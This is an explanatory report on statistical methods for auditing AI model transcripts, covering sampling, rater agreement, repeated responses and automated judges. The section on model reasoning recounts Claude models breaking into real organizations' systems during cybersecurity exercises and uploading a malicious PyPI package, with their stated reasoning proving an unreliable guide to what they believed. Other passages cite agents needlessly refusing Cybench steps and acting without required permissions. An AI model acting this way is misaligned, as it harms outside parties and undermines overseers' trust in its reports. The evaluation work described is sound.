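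To get a valid upper bound, the auditor can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each group and add the two Clopper-Pearson bounds. These are about 280 failures in the high-risk group and 515 in the low-risk group, for a total of 0.8% of all transcripts. Adding the bounds is somewhat cautious, but a simple random sample of 1,000 transcripts with two failures has a lower upper bound, 0.63%. Stratification made the estimate much more precise but raised the upper bound, because the bound depends mainly on how many of the 98,000 low-risk transcripts the auditor reads. An auditor who has to support a limit on the failure rate should therefore read more low-risk transcripts and fewer high-risk ones, even though this makes the estimate less precise.

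### Reading to discover and reading to count

When an auditor doesn't yet know what failures look like, the most useful transcripts are those most likely to reveal something new, and a random sample contains few of them.

In their seven-step guide, Dubois and colleagues suggest that if the items already have outcome scores, a reader should look at some from each score category, some with extreme scores, some that barely passed or failed, and some tasks on which repeated attempts got very different scores. For agents, besides the suspiciously short successes, they add runs with tool errors, runs that nearly reached a length limit (which may point to faulty tools or a badly designed task), and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. They also suggest varying the length of the transcripts. To cover more transcripts, a reader can look at only the beginning and end of some,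 or at the five turns on either side of an interesting moment.

Their worked example uses such reading to investigate why a model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The researchers opened low-scoring runs and found that the agent had sometimes declined a key step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" to see how common this was, but the search missed refusals in other words. They wrote a definition only after these steps. It covered four kinds of response, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal, and they had a language model apply it to whole transcripts.

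The researchers could not estimate the rate from the runs they had opened, because they had chosen those runs for their low scores. Pooling targeted and random readings can bias a rate badly. Suppose the airline's auditor opens 60 suspicious transcripts, finds 12 failures, and then finds two more in a random sample of 1,000. The pooled rate is 14 failures in 1,060 readings, or 1.3%, which is six times the true rate. Even with a properly stratified sample, the rate will be wrong if someone drops the weights. The 300/700 sample typically contains 30 failures in 1,000 readings, and reporting that as 3% overstates the rate by a factor of 14.

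The auditor can still use the 60 transcripts by treating them as a separate group. Because the auditor has read every item in that group, each has a weight of 1, meaning it represents only itself. If the auditor draws the random sample from the other 99,940 transcripts, the two failures in it represent about 200. Adding the 12 known failures gives 212, or 0.21%. This works however the auditor chose the 60, as long as there is a record of which ones they were.

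An auditor who wants to use the same readings to look harder at certain items and to count failures should assign each item's chance of selection in advance and record it. Weighting can't correct the estimate if nobody recorded how items were selected. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental health crises, which might make up only 5% of a chatbot's conversations but matter enough to sample at a higher rate.

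### Pinterest's daily samples

The image-sharing company Pinterest has used unequal-probability sampling at very large scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates what share of each day's views went to content that breaks a given policy. User reports can't provide this share, for much the same reason that the FDA's reports can't show how often side effects occur. The system had run daily for more than a year when the paper was written.

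Pinterest's existing safety models give each piece of content a risk score s. Instead of dividing the content into groups, the system gives each piece its own sampling weight, in a different sense of the word from the one above. Here the weight determines how likely the system is to select the item:

selection weight = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views that day, and the exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. Pinterest normally sets both to 1, so an item with twice the views and three times the risk score is about six times as likely to be drawn. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. New content without a risk score is assigned a typical one so that it can still be drawn.

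A language model then labels each selected item, following a policy description that experts have reviewed. To undo the unequal selection, the estimate divides each item's contribution by its selection probability p:

estimated prevalence = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

where Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The risk score affects which items the system selects, but never counts as evidence that an item is a violation. Pinterest can therefore change the models that produce the scores without shifting the estimate. Because the system stores each item's views by country, page and other categories, one sample can also provide estimates for all of them.

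In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 over sampling by views alone. The daily budgets for these areas range from 10,000 to 100,000 labels, and the whole system processes more than a million items a day. Pinterest can usually detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% between one week and another. Dobi and colleagues put the cost per label about 95% below that of human review. The efficiency therefore comes partly from the sampling and partly from replacing human reviewers with a language model, whose verdicts do not always match theirs. Pinterest does not publish the actual prevalence figures.

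In a simulation, favoring risky items more strongly made the estimate more precise only up to a point. The simulation used 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% range 46% narrower. Raising it to 2 narrowed the range by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the range was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. This was because a few items with tiny selection probabilities had such large weights that they dominated the estimate, much as one low-risk failure does in the airline audit.

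To watch for this, Pinterest calculates an *effective sample size*, using a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i²

where a_i is the weight of item i in the estimate. At γ = 4, it fell to about 1% of the number of labels. For the airline's 300/700 sample, the formula gives 728. That is how many random readings the 1,000 would be worth if the risk score were useless and both groups had the same failure rate. With a score that works, they are worth about 5,500. Kish's formula therefore measures how much an auditor risks by relying on the score, and leaves out what the auditor gains.

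The same limitation appeared when the researchers made the risk scores worse, as happens when a model becomes outdated. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the ranges became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider when it was severe. The effective sample size barely changed. The ranges widened because the sample contained fewer violations, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations.

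An auditor with 1,000 readings needs a much higher minimum chance of selection than Pinterest does. A tiny ε is enough to make the estimate right on average over many samples, and Pinterest draws tens of thousands of items every day and can average over a week. The auditor draws only one sample, in which an item with a tiny chance of selection could represent thousands of others.

### Choosing the next items from earlier verdicts

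The auditor can estimate each group's failure rate during the audit instead of guessing it beforehand. The obvious method is to read a small pilot sample from each group, estimate how much the verdicts vary, and use Neyman allocation for the remaining readings. This often goes badly wrong when failures are rare, because a group with no failures in its pilot sample has an estimated variation of zero and gets no further readings.

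Morikawa and colleagues simulated a population of 100,000 items in five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%. Using a very small pilot in this way gave squared errors 4 to 38 times as large as the ideal allocation's. Updating the allocation after every reading, while taking each estimate at face value, gave errors 5 to 79 times as large. Reading the same number of items from each group was only 36% to 49% worse than the ideal. On a real collection of online comments, the two learning methods did worse relative to the ideal as the budget grew. The pilot method's squared error was 1.3 times the ideal with 100 labels and 15.7 times with 2,000, because the extra labels kept going to the wrong groups.

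Their own method, TS-Neyman, accounts for the uncertainty in estimating a group's variation from only a few readings. Before each reading, it draws a plausible value for each group's variation from a probability distribution, which is wider for groups with few readings. It then picks the group where one more reading would reduce the overall error most if the drawn values were correct. A neglected group will eventually draw a high value and get another reading. In the same simulation, the method's squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. Morikawa and colleagues still advise setting a minimum number of readings per group, because a method that minimizes the overall error may neglect a small group that matters for safety.

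Using a pilot to decide how many items to read in each group can also bias the estimates. If the pilot happens to find too few failures in a group, the auditor reads little more there, and the pilot keeps a large share in the group's average. If it finds too many, the auditor reads much more, which dilutes the pilot's error. Averaging all the readings in each group therefore makes rare failures look even rarer. In the experiments by Liu, Zou and colleagues, this pooling biased estimates by up to 1.83 percentage points. When pilots determined the allocation, nominal 95% ranges contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system.

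The auditor can correct this in the same way as for the 60 suspicious transcripts, by counting each pilot item only as itself and using the later random sample to represent only the items that the pilot left unread. The resulting estimate is unbiased, but it gives the pilot readings little weight. Even when the final allocation was proportional, the estimate had about 19% more squared error than one from a single proportional sample of the same total size.

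Other methods choose individual items. In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès have a model predict every verdict and then give each item a chance of being read that rises with the model's uncertainty. Their sequential version goes through the items in a fixed order and cannot return to one it has skipped. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, instead choose the next item from all the unread ones and update the predictions after each verdict. Every reading produces a new estimate of the total number of failures:

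failures found so far + predicted failures among the unread items + (verdict − prediction) / q

where the verdict is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and q is the chance that the item had of being drawn in that round. The final estimate is the average over all rounds, divided by the number of items.

Suppose the model gives a transcript a 2% chance of being a failure, and the auditor draws it with a chance of one in 50,000, about twice its chance under random selection. If the transcript is a failure, the correction for that round is 0.98 × 50,000, or 49,000 failures. Averaged over 1,000 readings, that adds 49 failures to the estimated total. If the transcript is acceptable, the correction subtracts one failure from the total. When the 2% is accurate, the additions and subtractions cancel on average, and when it is wrong, they pull the estimate toward the truth. This requires the auditor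 to set the prediction and the selection chances using only earlier verdicts, and to give every unread item a chance above some minimum. ATLAS, the method tested on the Kenyan wildlife records, corrects its predictions in a similar way.

A method whose estimates are right on average can still report untrustworthy ranges. Wu and colleagues tested their method on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. They labeled 2.5% of the transactions, about 3,560, and repeated the process 1,000 times. The nominal 95% ranges contained the true fraud rate in 64.6% of the runs. The rates were 82.0% and 63.4% for two other methods that let predictions guide the selection, and 92.1% for random sampling.

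The researchers suspect that much of the shortfall came from frauds that looked safe. Their initial model gave 39 of the 223 frauds less than a 1% probability of being fraud. Half the selection weight was spread evenly across all items, so each of these frauds was still at least about half as likely to be picked as in a random sample. But a run that missed all of them produced too low an estimate and too narrow a range, for the same reason as the airline audit with no low-risk failures.

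The gain from adaptive selection also depends on the method it is compared with. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested a version that first draws a pilot sample to check the model's uncertainty. It beat random selection following the same pilot for 18 of their 19 systems, but beat ordinary proportional sampling within score groups for only four. For an audit of rare failures, it seems sensible to fix the groups and the allocation in advance, with a generous share for the low-risk group, and to report the exact bound for that group beside the overall estimate.

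## How do item verdicts add up to a claim about the model?

Suppose the auditor reads 150 randomly chosen conversations in which a customer asked the airline's agent for a refund. The outcome score records whether the agent paid the refund, and the process check records whether it looked up the booking and applied the right rule.

| Outcome score | Well supported | Not supported | Undetermined | Total |
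|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 80 | 12 | 8 | 100 |
| Granted | 41 | 6 | 3 | 50 |

In the 12 unsupported refusals, the agent either didn't open the booking or cited a rule that doesn't exist. In the eight undetermined ones, the log lacks a tool's output, so the auditor can't tell what information the agent had when it refused.

*BABA-Bench* (2026) gives real counts of this kind from 1,974 runs of agents acting on behalf of patients. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 runs, but in 254 of those (28%) they broke at least one rule, most often by acting without a required permission. The share rose from 11% in the easiest setting to 45% in the hardest, so the 28% depends on the benchmark's mix of settings as well as on the agents.

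### Undetermined verdicts

The share of well-supported refusals in the sample is between 80%, if none of the eight undetermined refusals were well supported, and 88%, if all of them were. The width of this range is the share of undetermined verdicts, and *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that no valid range can be narrower without further information or assumptions.

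Dropping the eight undetermined refusals would give 80 out of 92, or 87%. That figure is reliable only if those eight resemble the others, which is doubtful here. Logs may be incomplete because a tool failed, and an agent that gets no answer from a tool may be more likely to invent a reason.

To account for sampling error, the auditor calculates the lower Clopper-Pearson limit as if all eight were unsupported and the upper limit as if all eight were supported. The auditor can then report both ranges: "Between 80% and 88% of the sampled refusals were well supported. Allowing for sampling error, the share among all refusals is between 71% and 94%." With 1,000 refusals in the same proportions, the second range would shrink to about 77% to 90%, but reading more refusals would never make it narrower than 80% to 88%. Anyone who wants a more precise answer can compare the two ranges to decide whether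 to read more refusals or improve the logs.

The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, draws the same distinction between statistical imprecision and problems that remain however large the sample grows. He argues for reporting ranges because people with different views can agree on conclusions that need only weak assumptions, and warns that the "lure of incredible certitude" leads researchers to assume more than they can defend. For the many researchers who still prefer a single number, an auditor can also report the 87%, as long as the assumption behind it is stated alongside.

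For an upper bound on failures, undetermined items again count as failures, which here gives 20 in 100 instead of 12. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked 30 verdicts by automatic judges and answered "can't tell" for two. The researchers left those two out of the agreement figures and did not count them as clean. Leaving them out is reasonable when measuring agreement, but an estimate of the failure rate has to include them.

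### When readers make mistakes

The same check shows that a close reading can be wrong. In one disagreement, the human reader ignored file edits that seemed immaterial, but the rubric counted any file edit, and the researchers concluded that the reader had misread it.

The usual protection is to have two people label each item. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labeled outputs of phone-use agents as safe, unsafe or failed for lack of ability. Neither could see which model had produced an output, its automatic score or the other expert's label. The researchers measured agreement between the two before a third expert settled the uncertain cases.

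Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two readers who both call almost everything acceptable will agree most of the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. But it also depends on how common failures are. Suppose two readers each catch 80% of failures, wrongly flag 1% of acceptable items, and make their mistakes independently:

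| True failure rate | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 98% | 0.35 |

The readers are equally good in both rows, but when failures are rare, one statistic makes them look better and the other makes them look worse. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that such lopsided labels are common in safety evaluation. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), 75 of 81 human labels for one behavior were negative, and kappa was only 0.29. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing the problem in 1990. It reports that five judges agreed 97.5% of the time on average on a set of 473 prompts, but kappa was uninformative because the consensus label was the same for every prompt.

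*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of exactly zero where one annotator gave every item the same label. It also reports Gwet's AC1, an alternative that stays high in such cases. For a safety audit, AC1 can be too reassuring. If two readers each flag two of 100 transcripts but not the same two, they agree on 96%, kappa is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.96, even though they agree on no failures. Publishing the four counts behind these statistics is more informative: the number of items flagged by both readers, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither.

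Those counts also give a rough idea of how many failures both readers missed. Suppose one reader finds 20 failures, the other finds 18, and 15 are the same. The first reader caught 15 of the second's 18, or 83%. If the first reader caught 83% of all failures, there are about 20/0.83 = 24. The two readers together found 23, so they missed about one. This assumes that they raise no false alarms and that their misses are independent. If they overlook the same subtle failures, the estimated total will be too low. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without independence, Dawid and Skene's standard method of estimating raters' errors from their verdicts alone no longer works. Outside evidence on the readers' accuracy then gives a range for the total. For example, if readers raise no false alarms and catch between 80% and 95% of known failures in tests, finding 12 failures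 implies a total between 12.6 and 15.

Double reading is informative only if the second reader does not know the first verdict. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, the human reviewer could see the automatic labels and confirmed all the labels of 67 of the 90 transcripts in a single step. For one detector, the reported agreement of 67 out of 67 comes entirely from those confirmations.

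Rechecking only the failures can remove false alarms but can't find missed failures, so it can only lower the measured failure rate. Auditors are tempted to do it because reading everything twice doubles the work. The airline's auditor could instead reread the 12 unsupported refusals and a random 20 of the 80 well-supported ones, counting each error among those 20 as four.

Some disagreements disappear when readers answer narrower questions. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two people independently label 120 customer service conversations. They made separate judgments about whether the agent had completed the task, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. Im also published the records of how disagreements were settled, so outsiders can see which verdicts were close calls.

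### When the model's reasoning is the main evidence

Two careful readers can also agree and both be wrong because they trust the same weak evidence. During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, several Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concluded that the models had largely believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and therefore called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

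In September, Anthropic revised this judgment, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their chain of thought, and in July Anthropic had accepted this as what they believed.

The new analysis examined Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Researchers showed each tool output from the run to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly reached that conclusion after only 1% of its actions.

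The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, as often as before. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. The model abandoned its original route to the upload only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness.

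This evidence also has gaps. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and in a replay the model may continue bad behavior simply because it appears earlier in the transcript. Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions the most, because researchers have the most experience with them. The mistake in July was to treat the models' stated reasoning as sufficient to judge what they believed. "Undetermined" would have been a more defensible verdict on belief, even though the logs had already established what the models did.

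The airline's auditor faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If 30 of the 80 well-supported refusals have only the agent's own explanation as evidence, a strict auditor would reclassify them as undetermined, and the range would widen from 80–88% to 50–88%.

Replays also showed that a transcript can be judged correctly and still be a poor guide to what the model usually does. In one run, an internal research model recognized that it was attacking a real company and stopped, which Anthropic had counted in July as an encouraging sign. When the researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

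### What repeated responses are worth

Auditors can learn about a model's usual behavior by collecting several responses to the same prompt. These responses tend to resemble each other, so a repeat response adds less information than a response to a new prompt. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between prompts. A repeat is as informative as a new prompt when ρ is 0 and adds nothing when ρ is 1, because all responses to a prompt then get the same verdict.

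As with families of similar test prompts, m correlated responses per prompt multiply the variance of the estimated failure rate by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the auditor collects 10 responses to each of 200 prompts, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 5.5, so the 2,000 responses have an effective sample size of 2,000/5.5, or about 364. Collecting more responses per prompt could not raise it above 200/0.5 = 400. Repeated ratings from an automatic judge are limited in the same way. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

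Tasks with the same average score can have very different correlations between repeated results on the same question. In NIST's report on statistical models, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. Results on the table task were more consistent for each question but varied more between questions, so repeats would add less there. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends always reporting the correlation next to the accuracy when evaluating agents.

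How much the correlation matters depends on the population in the claim. With a failure rate of 5% and ρ = 0.5, the 95% margins are:

| 2,000 responses | Claim | Margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 prompts, one response each | all similar prompts | 1.0 |
| 200 prompts, ten responses each | all similar prompts | 2.2 |
| 200 prompts, ten responses each | these 200 prompts only | 0.7 |

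An auditor who treats the 2,000 responses as independent gets 1.0 in every row, which is too small for a claim about new prompts and too large for a claim about these 200. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found both errors in real data in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026). They had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each under two sets of instructions. Intervals from the pooled runs were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

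The effective sample size works less well for upper bounds. Suppose none of the 2,000 responses fails. Treating them as independent gives a bound of 0.15%, and using the effective sample size of 364 in the Clopper-Pearson formula gives 0.82%. Kaur advises against the second calculation because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modeling the dependence instead. The beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5 gives 0.51%. An auditor who does not want to assume a value of ρ can count prompts. None of the 200 prompts produced a failure, so the share of prompts that would produce at least one in ten responses is below 1.49%, and the failure rate per response cannot be higher than that share.

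### Failures per prompt and failures per response

The rate per response and the rate per prompt measure different risks. If every prompt has a 2% chance of failure on each response, about 18% of prompts will fail at least once in ten tries. If 2% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, only 2% will fail at least once. The rate per response is 2% in both cases. That rate describes the risk to a customer who asks once. The rate per prompt matters more for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a harmful answer can ask repeatedly. It should be reported with the number of responses per prompt, since it can rise with more tries.

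A fixed budget raises the question of when to add prompts and when to add repeats. If a new prompt costs c_p and each response costs c_r to produce and read, the formula that Zhou, Wen and colleagues use for the best number of responses per prompt becomes

m = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ × c_p/c_r )

If ρ is 0.5, a prompt takes two hours to write and check, and a response takes half an hour to read, the best number of responses per prompt is two. If the prompts come from stored conversations and take almost no time to prepare, it is one. In the programming study, the median correlation was 0.74, and even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%. The researchers recommend two or three repeats in a pilot, mainly to measure the correlation, and using the rest of the budget for new problems. They tested only one benchmark, with fairly little randomness in the models' output,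 and repeats would help more where models behave less consistently.

Repeats are much more valuable when the auditor wants to know about individual prompts. In *The Instability of Safety* (first released in December 2025), Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The seed fixes the random choices in a response, and the temperature controls the amount of randomness. A language model then labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The labels varied across the 20 responses for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model tested.

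| Temperature | Requests whose label changed across five seeds (range over four models) | One response matches the majority of five (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–12% | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 10–18% | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 11–20% | 92.8% |
| 1.0 | 13–24% | 90.3% |

With all temperatures pooled, a single response's label matched the majority label of the 20 responses in 92.5% of cases. Some labels changed because the judge was inconsistent. For one model, 154 requests each got five identical responses at temperature 0, yet the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of them. The share of requests that changed label also depended on how Larsen counted partial compliance. It averaged 24.9% across the four models, but fell to 17.8% when he counted partial compliance as compliance and 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. The models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen warns that larger ones may behave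 differently.

Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and more at high temperatures, which is sensible for deciding which requests a model usually refuses. An audit of the overall refusal rate doesn't necessarily need three, because one response per prompt already gives an unbiased estimate, and adding prompts usually improves it more than adding responses. Labeling each request by its most common verdict can also miss the danger. For one request for a copyrighted passage, the most common verdict was "refused", with ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Among the combinations of model and request with any full compliance, the median expected number of tries to get the first fully compliant answer was two.

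### Pooling across tasks

The airline's agent performs many tasks, and the auditor may have only a few readings for each. Separate estimates are then very imprecise, while one overall rate ignores the differences between tasks. A *hierarchical model* is a compromise that treats each task's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution, which the auditor estimates from all the tasks together. Each task's estimate lies between its observed rate and the overall rate, and estimates based on fewer readings move further toward the overall rate. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

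In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. It can represent responses within questions, questions within subject areas, and several AI models at once. They recommend it especially for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared it with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, its estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole groups of results.

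Stability is useful, but an estimate can be stable because the model has moved an unusual task toward the others. Suppose the auditor reads 20 conversations for each of 20 tasks, and the agent fails in 4 of the 20 about rebooking canceled flights. On their own, these readings give a rate of 20%, with a 95% range of 6% to 44%. Suppose also that the fitted distribution across tasks is Beta(1, 49), with an average of 2%. The pooled estimate for rebooking is

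(1 + 4) / (50 + 20) = 7.1%

with a 95% range of about 2% to 14%, which leaves out the rate the auditor actually observed. If the four failures were bad luck, pooling has corrected an overestimate. If rebooking depends on a faulty tool that no other task uses, pooling has hidden most of the problem.

The calculation assumes that, before reading, the auditor had no reason to expect rebooking to differ from the other tasks. This assumption is often reasonable for questions in one exam but less so for an agent's tasks, which may use different tools and carry different risks. NIST likewise notes that such models give narrower intervals but require additional assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. It seems prudent to publish each task's raw counts and unpooled bound next to the pooled estimate, and to investigate any task where they differ widely.

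### Several behaviors and degrees of harm

Audits usually look for more than one kind of failure. Suppose the auditor checks each conversation for 20 behaviors, such as forbidden refunds, leaked personal data and invented rules. If each behavior has its own 95% bound, up to one of the 20 bounds will be too low on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

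A simple remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of behaviors, here 20. Each bound then has a 0.25% chance of being too low, and the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%, even if the errors are related. For a behavior with no failures in 300 conversations, the bound rises from 0.99% to 1.98%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% for a behavior takes 597 conversations without a failure instead of 299. The auditor only has to read about twice as many conversations, because they can check each one for all 20 behaviors.

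The correction is unnecessary if the airline will release the agent only when all 20 behaviors pass. An agent that fails on 1% of conversations in any one category has less than a 5% chance of passing that category's test, so its chance of release is also below 5%. But this rule can also reject most good agents. If each behavior occurs in 0.05% of conversations, independently of the others, an agent has an 86% chance of passing any one test of 299 conversations but only a 5% chance of passing all 20. The correction is necessary if the auditor reports whichever categories look best after reading the conversations.

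Combining all categories into one average avoids the need for a separate bound on each, but hides what the failures are. Suppose one agent makes a minor mistake, such as quoting the wrong baggage fee, in 2% of conversations. A second agent makes such mistakes in 1% of conversations, but sends a passenger's passport details to a stranger in another 0.1%. The second agent has the lower overall failure rate, 1.1% against 2%, but would expose about 50 passengers' passport details in 50,000 conversations.

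Weighting failures by severity can reverse that ranking, but the weights are value judgments, and they have no effect on a failure missing from the sample. A random sample of 200 of the second agent's conversations has an 82% chance of including no leaked passport. The auditor should therefore report counts and an upper bound for each severity level. With no leaks in 200 conversations, the uncorrected bound is 1.49%, about 15 times the second agent's actual rate.

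## Can an automated judge replace most of the reading?

An auditor who reads 200 conversations will probably miss a passport leak that occurs in one out of 1,000. A *judge*, a language model or classifier that gives automatic verdicts, could check every stored conversation. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable items it leaves unflagged.

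Suppose 100 of the airline's 100,000 transcripts contain a leak (0.1%), and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 90 of the 100 transcripts with leaks and 999 of the 99,900 without. The reported rate is therefore 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the flags are correct. Auditors who read only the flagged transcripts would not find the ten leaks the judge missed.

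This judge is right about 99% of all transcripts, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9%. The raw rate also moves little when the true rate changes a lot. If leaks doubled to 0.2%, the raw rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%. The raw rate is too high for rare failures, but once the true rate is above 9.1%, it is too low because this judge's missed failures outnumber its false alarms.

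### Subtracting the judge's errors

Flags come from true failures and from false alarms, so

reported rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Solving this for the failure rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*:

failure rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. For the airline, the correction gives 0.00089/0.89, or exactly 0.1%.

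The correction subtracts about one percentage point of false alarms from a reported rate of 1.09%, so a small error in the specificity has a large effect. If the auditor assumes a specificity of 99% but it is really 98.9%, the reported rate is 1.19% and the corrected estimate is 0.21%, twice the true rate. If it is 99.1%, the corrected estimate falls slightly below zero. Errors in the sensitivity matter less. If the judge catches only 45% of leaks, half of what the auditor assumes, the corrected estimate is 0.05%.

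To measure specificity, the auditor has to read acceptable items and count how many of them the judge flagged. Knowing it to within 0.1 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.001² = 38,032

acceptable items, or about 19,000 hours of reading. Even then, the corrected leak rate has a margin of 0.11 points, which is more than the rate itself. An auditor who ignored the judge and simply counted the leaks in 38,000 random transcripts would get a margin of 0.03 points.

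### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It works as follows:

1. The judge gives a verdict on all N items, with 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable item, and the auditor takes the average.
2. A person closely reads a random n of the items.
3. For each of these, the auditor subtracts the judge's verdict from the person's. The difference is 1 for a missed failure, −1 for a false alarm and 0 if they agree.
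4. The auditor adds the average difference to the judge's average.

estimated failure rate = (judge's average over N items) + (average of human − judge over n items)

Suppose the judge flags 1.09% of all the airline's transcripts. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, the judge flags 11 and the person finds one leak. The average difference (person minus judge) is −1.0 percentage points, and adding it to 1.09% gives an estimated leak rate of 0.09%.

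The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, since the random subset reveals the judge's average error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. A bad judge makes the result imprecise, as the variance shows:

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

The judge's part of the variance is negligible when N is large, and it disappears if the claim covers only the N items that the judge has checked. Without a judge, the estimate from reading the n items has a variance of Var(human)/n, so PPI helps only when the differences between the human and judge verdicts vary less than the human verdicts do. For the leaks, the differences vary ten times as much. If the judge had flagged 14 of the 1,000 transcripts instead of 11, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would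 have been −0.21%.

A tuned version, PPI++, limits this damage by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimated failure rate = (human average over n) + λ × (judge's average over N − judge's average over n)

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. The best weight is

λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge)]

For large N, this reduces the variance to Var(human) × (1 − ρ²) / n, where ρ is the correlation between the human's and the judge's verdicts. For the leaks, the best λ is only about 0.08. With that λ, the sample with 14 flags and one leak gives an estimate of 0.07% instead of −0.21%.

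A judge may be good at checking refunds and poor at checking privacy. *Stratified PPI* therefore calculates a separate estimate, with its own λ, for each group of items, then averages the estimates weighted by group size.

### The R-Judge case

Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, present GLIDE, a software library for these methods, and test it on R-Judge, an agent safety benchmark. R-Judge contains 568 conversations between users and agents in five domains, including finance and programming. Experts labeled 52.5% of the conversations unsafe and the rest safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as the judge without any examples, labeled 65.5% unsafe, which overestimated the rate by 13 percentage points.

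The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels, estimated the unsafe share, and repeated this 1,000 times. They compared these 90% intervals:

| Method | Average width, percentage points | Equivalent number of expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 expert labels alone | 16.4 | 100 |
| PPI++ | 13.7 | 143 |
| PPI++, labels chosen by the judge's uncertainty | 13.5 | 148 |
| Stratified PPI++, by domain | 13.1 | 157 |
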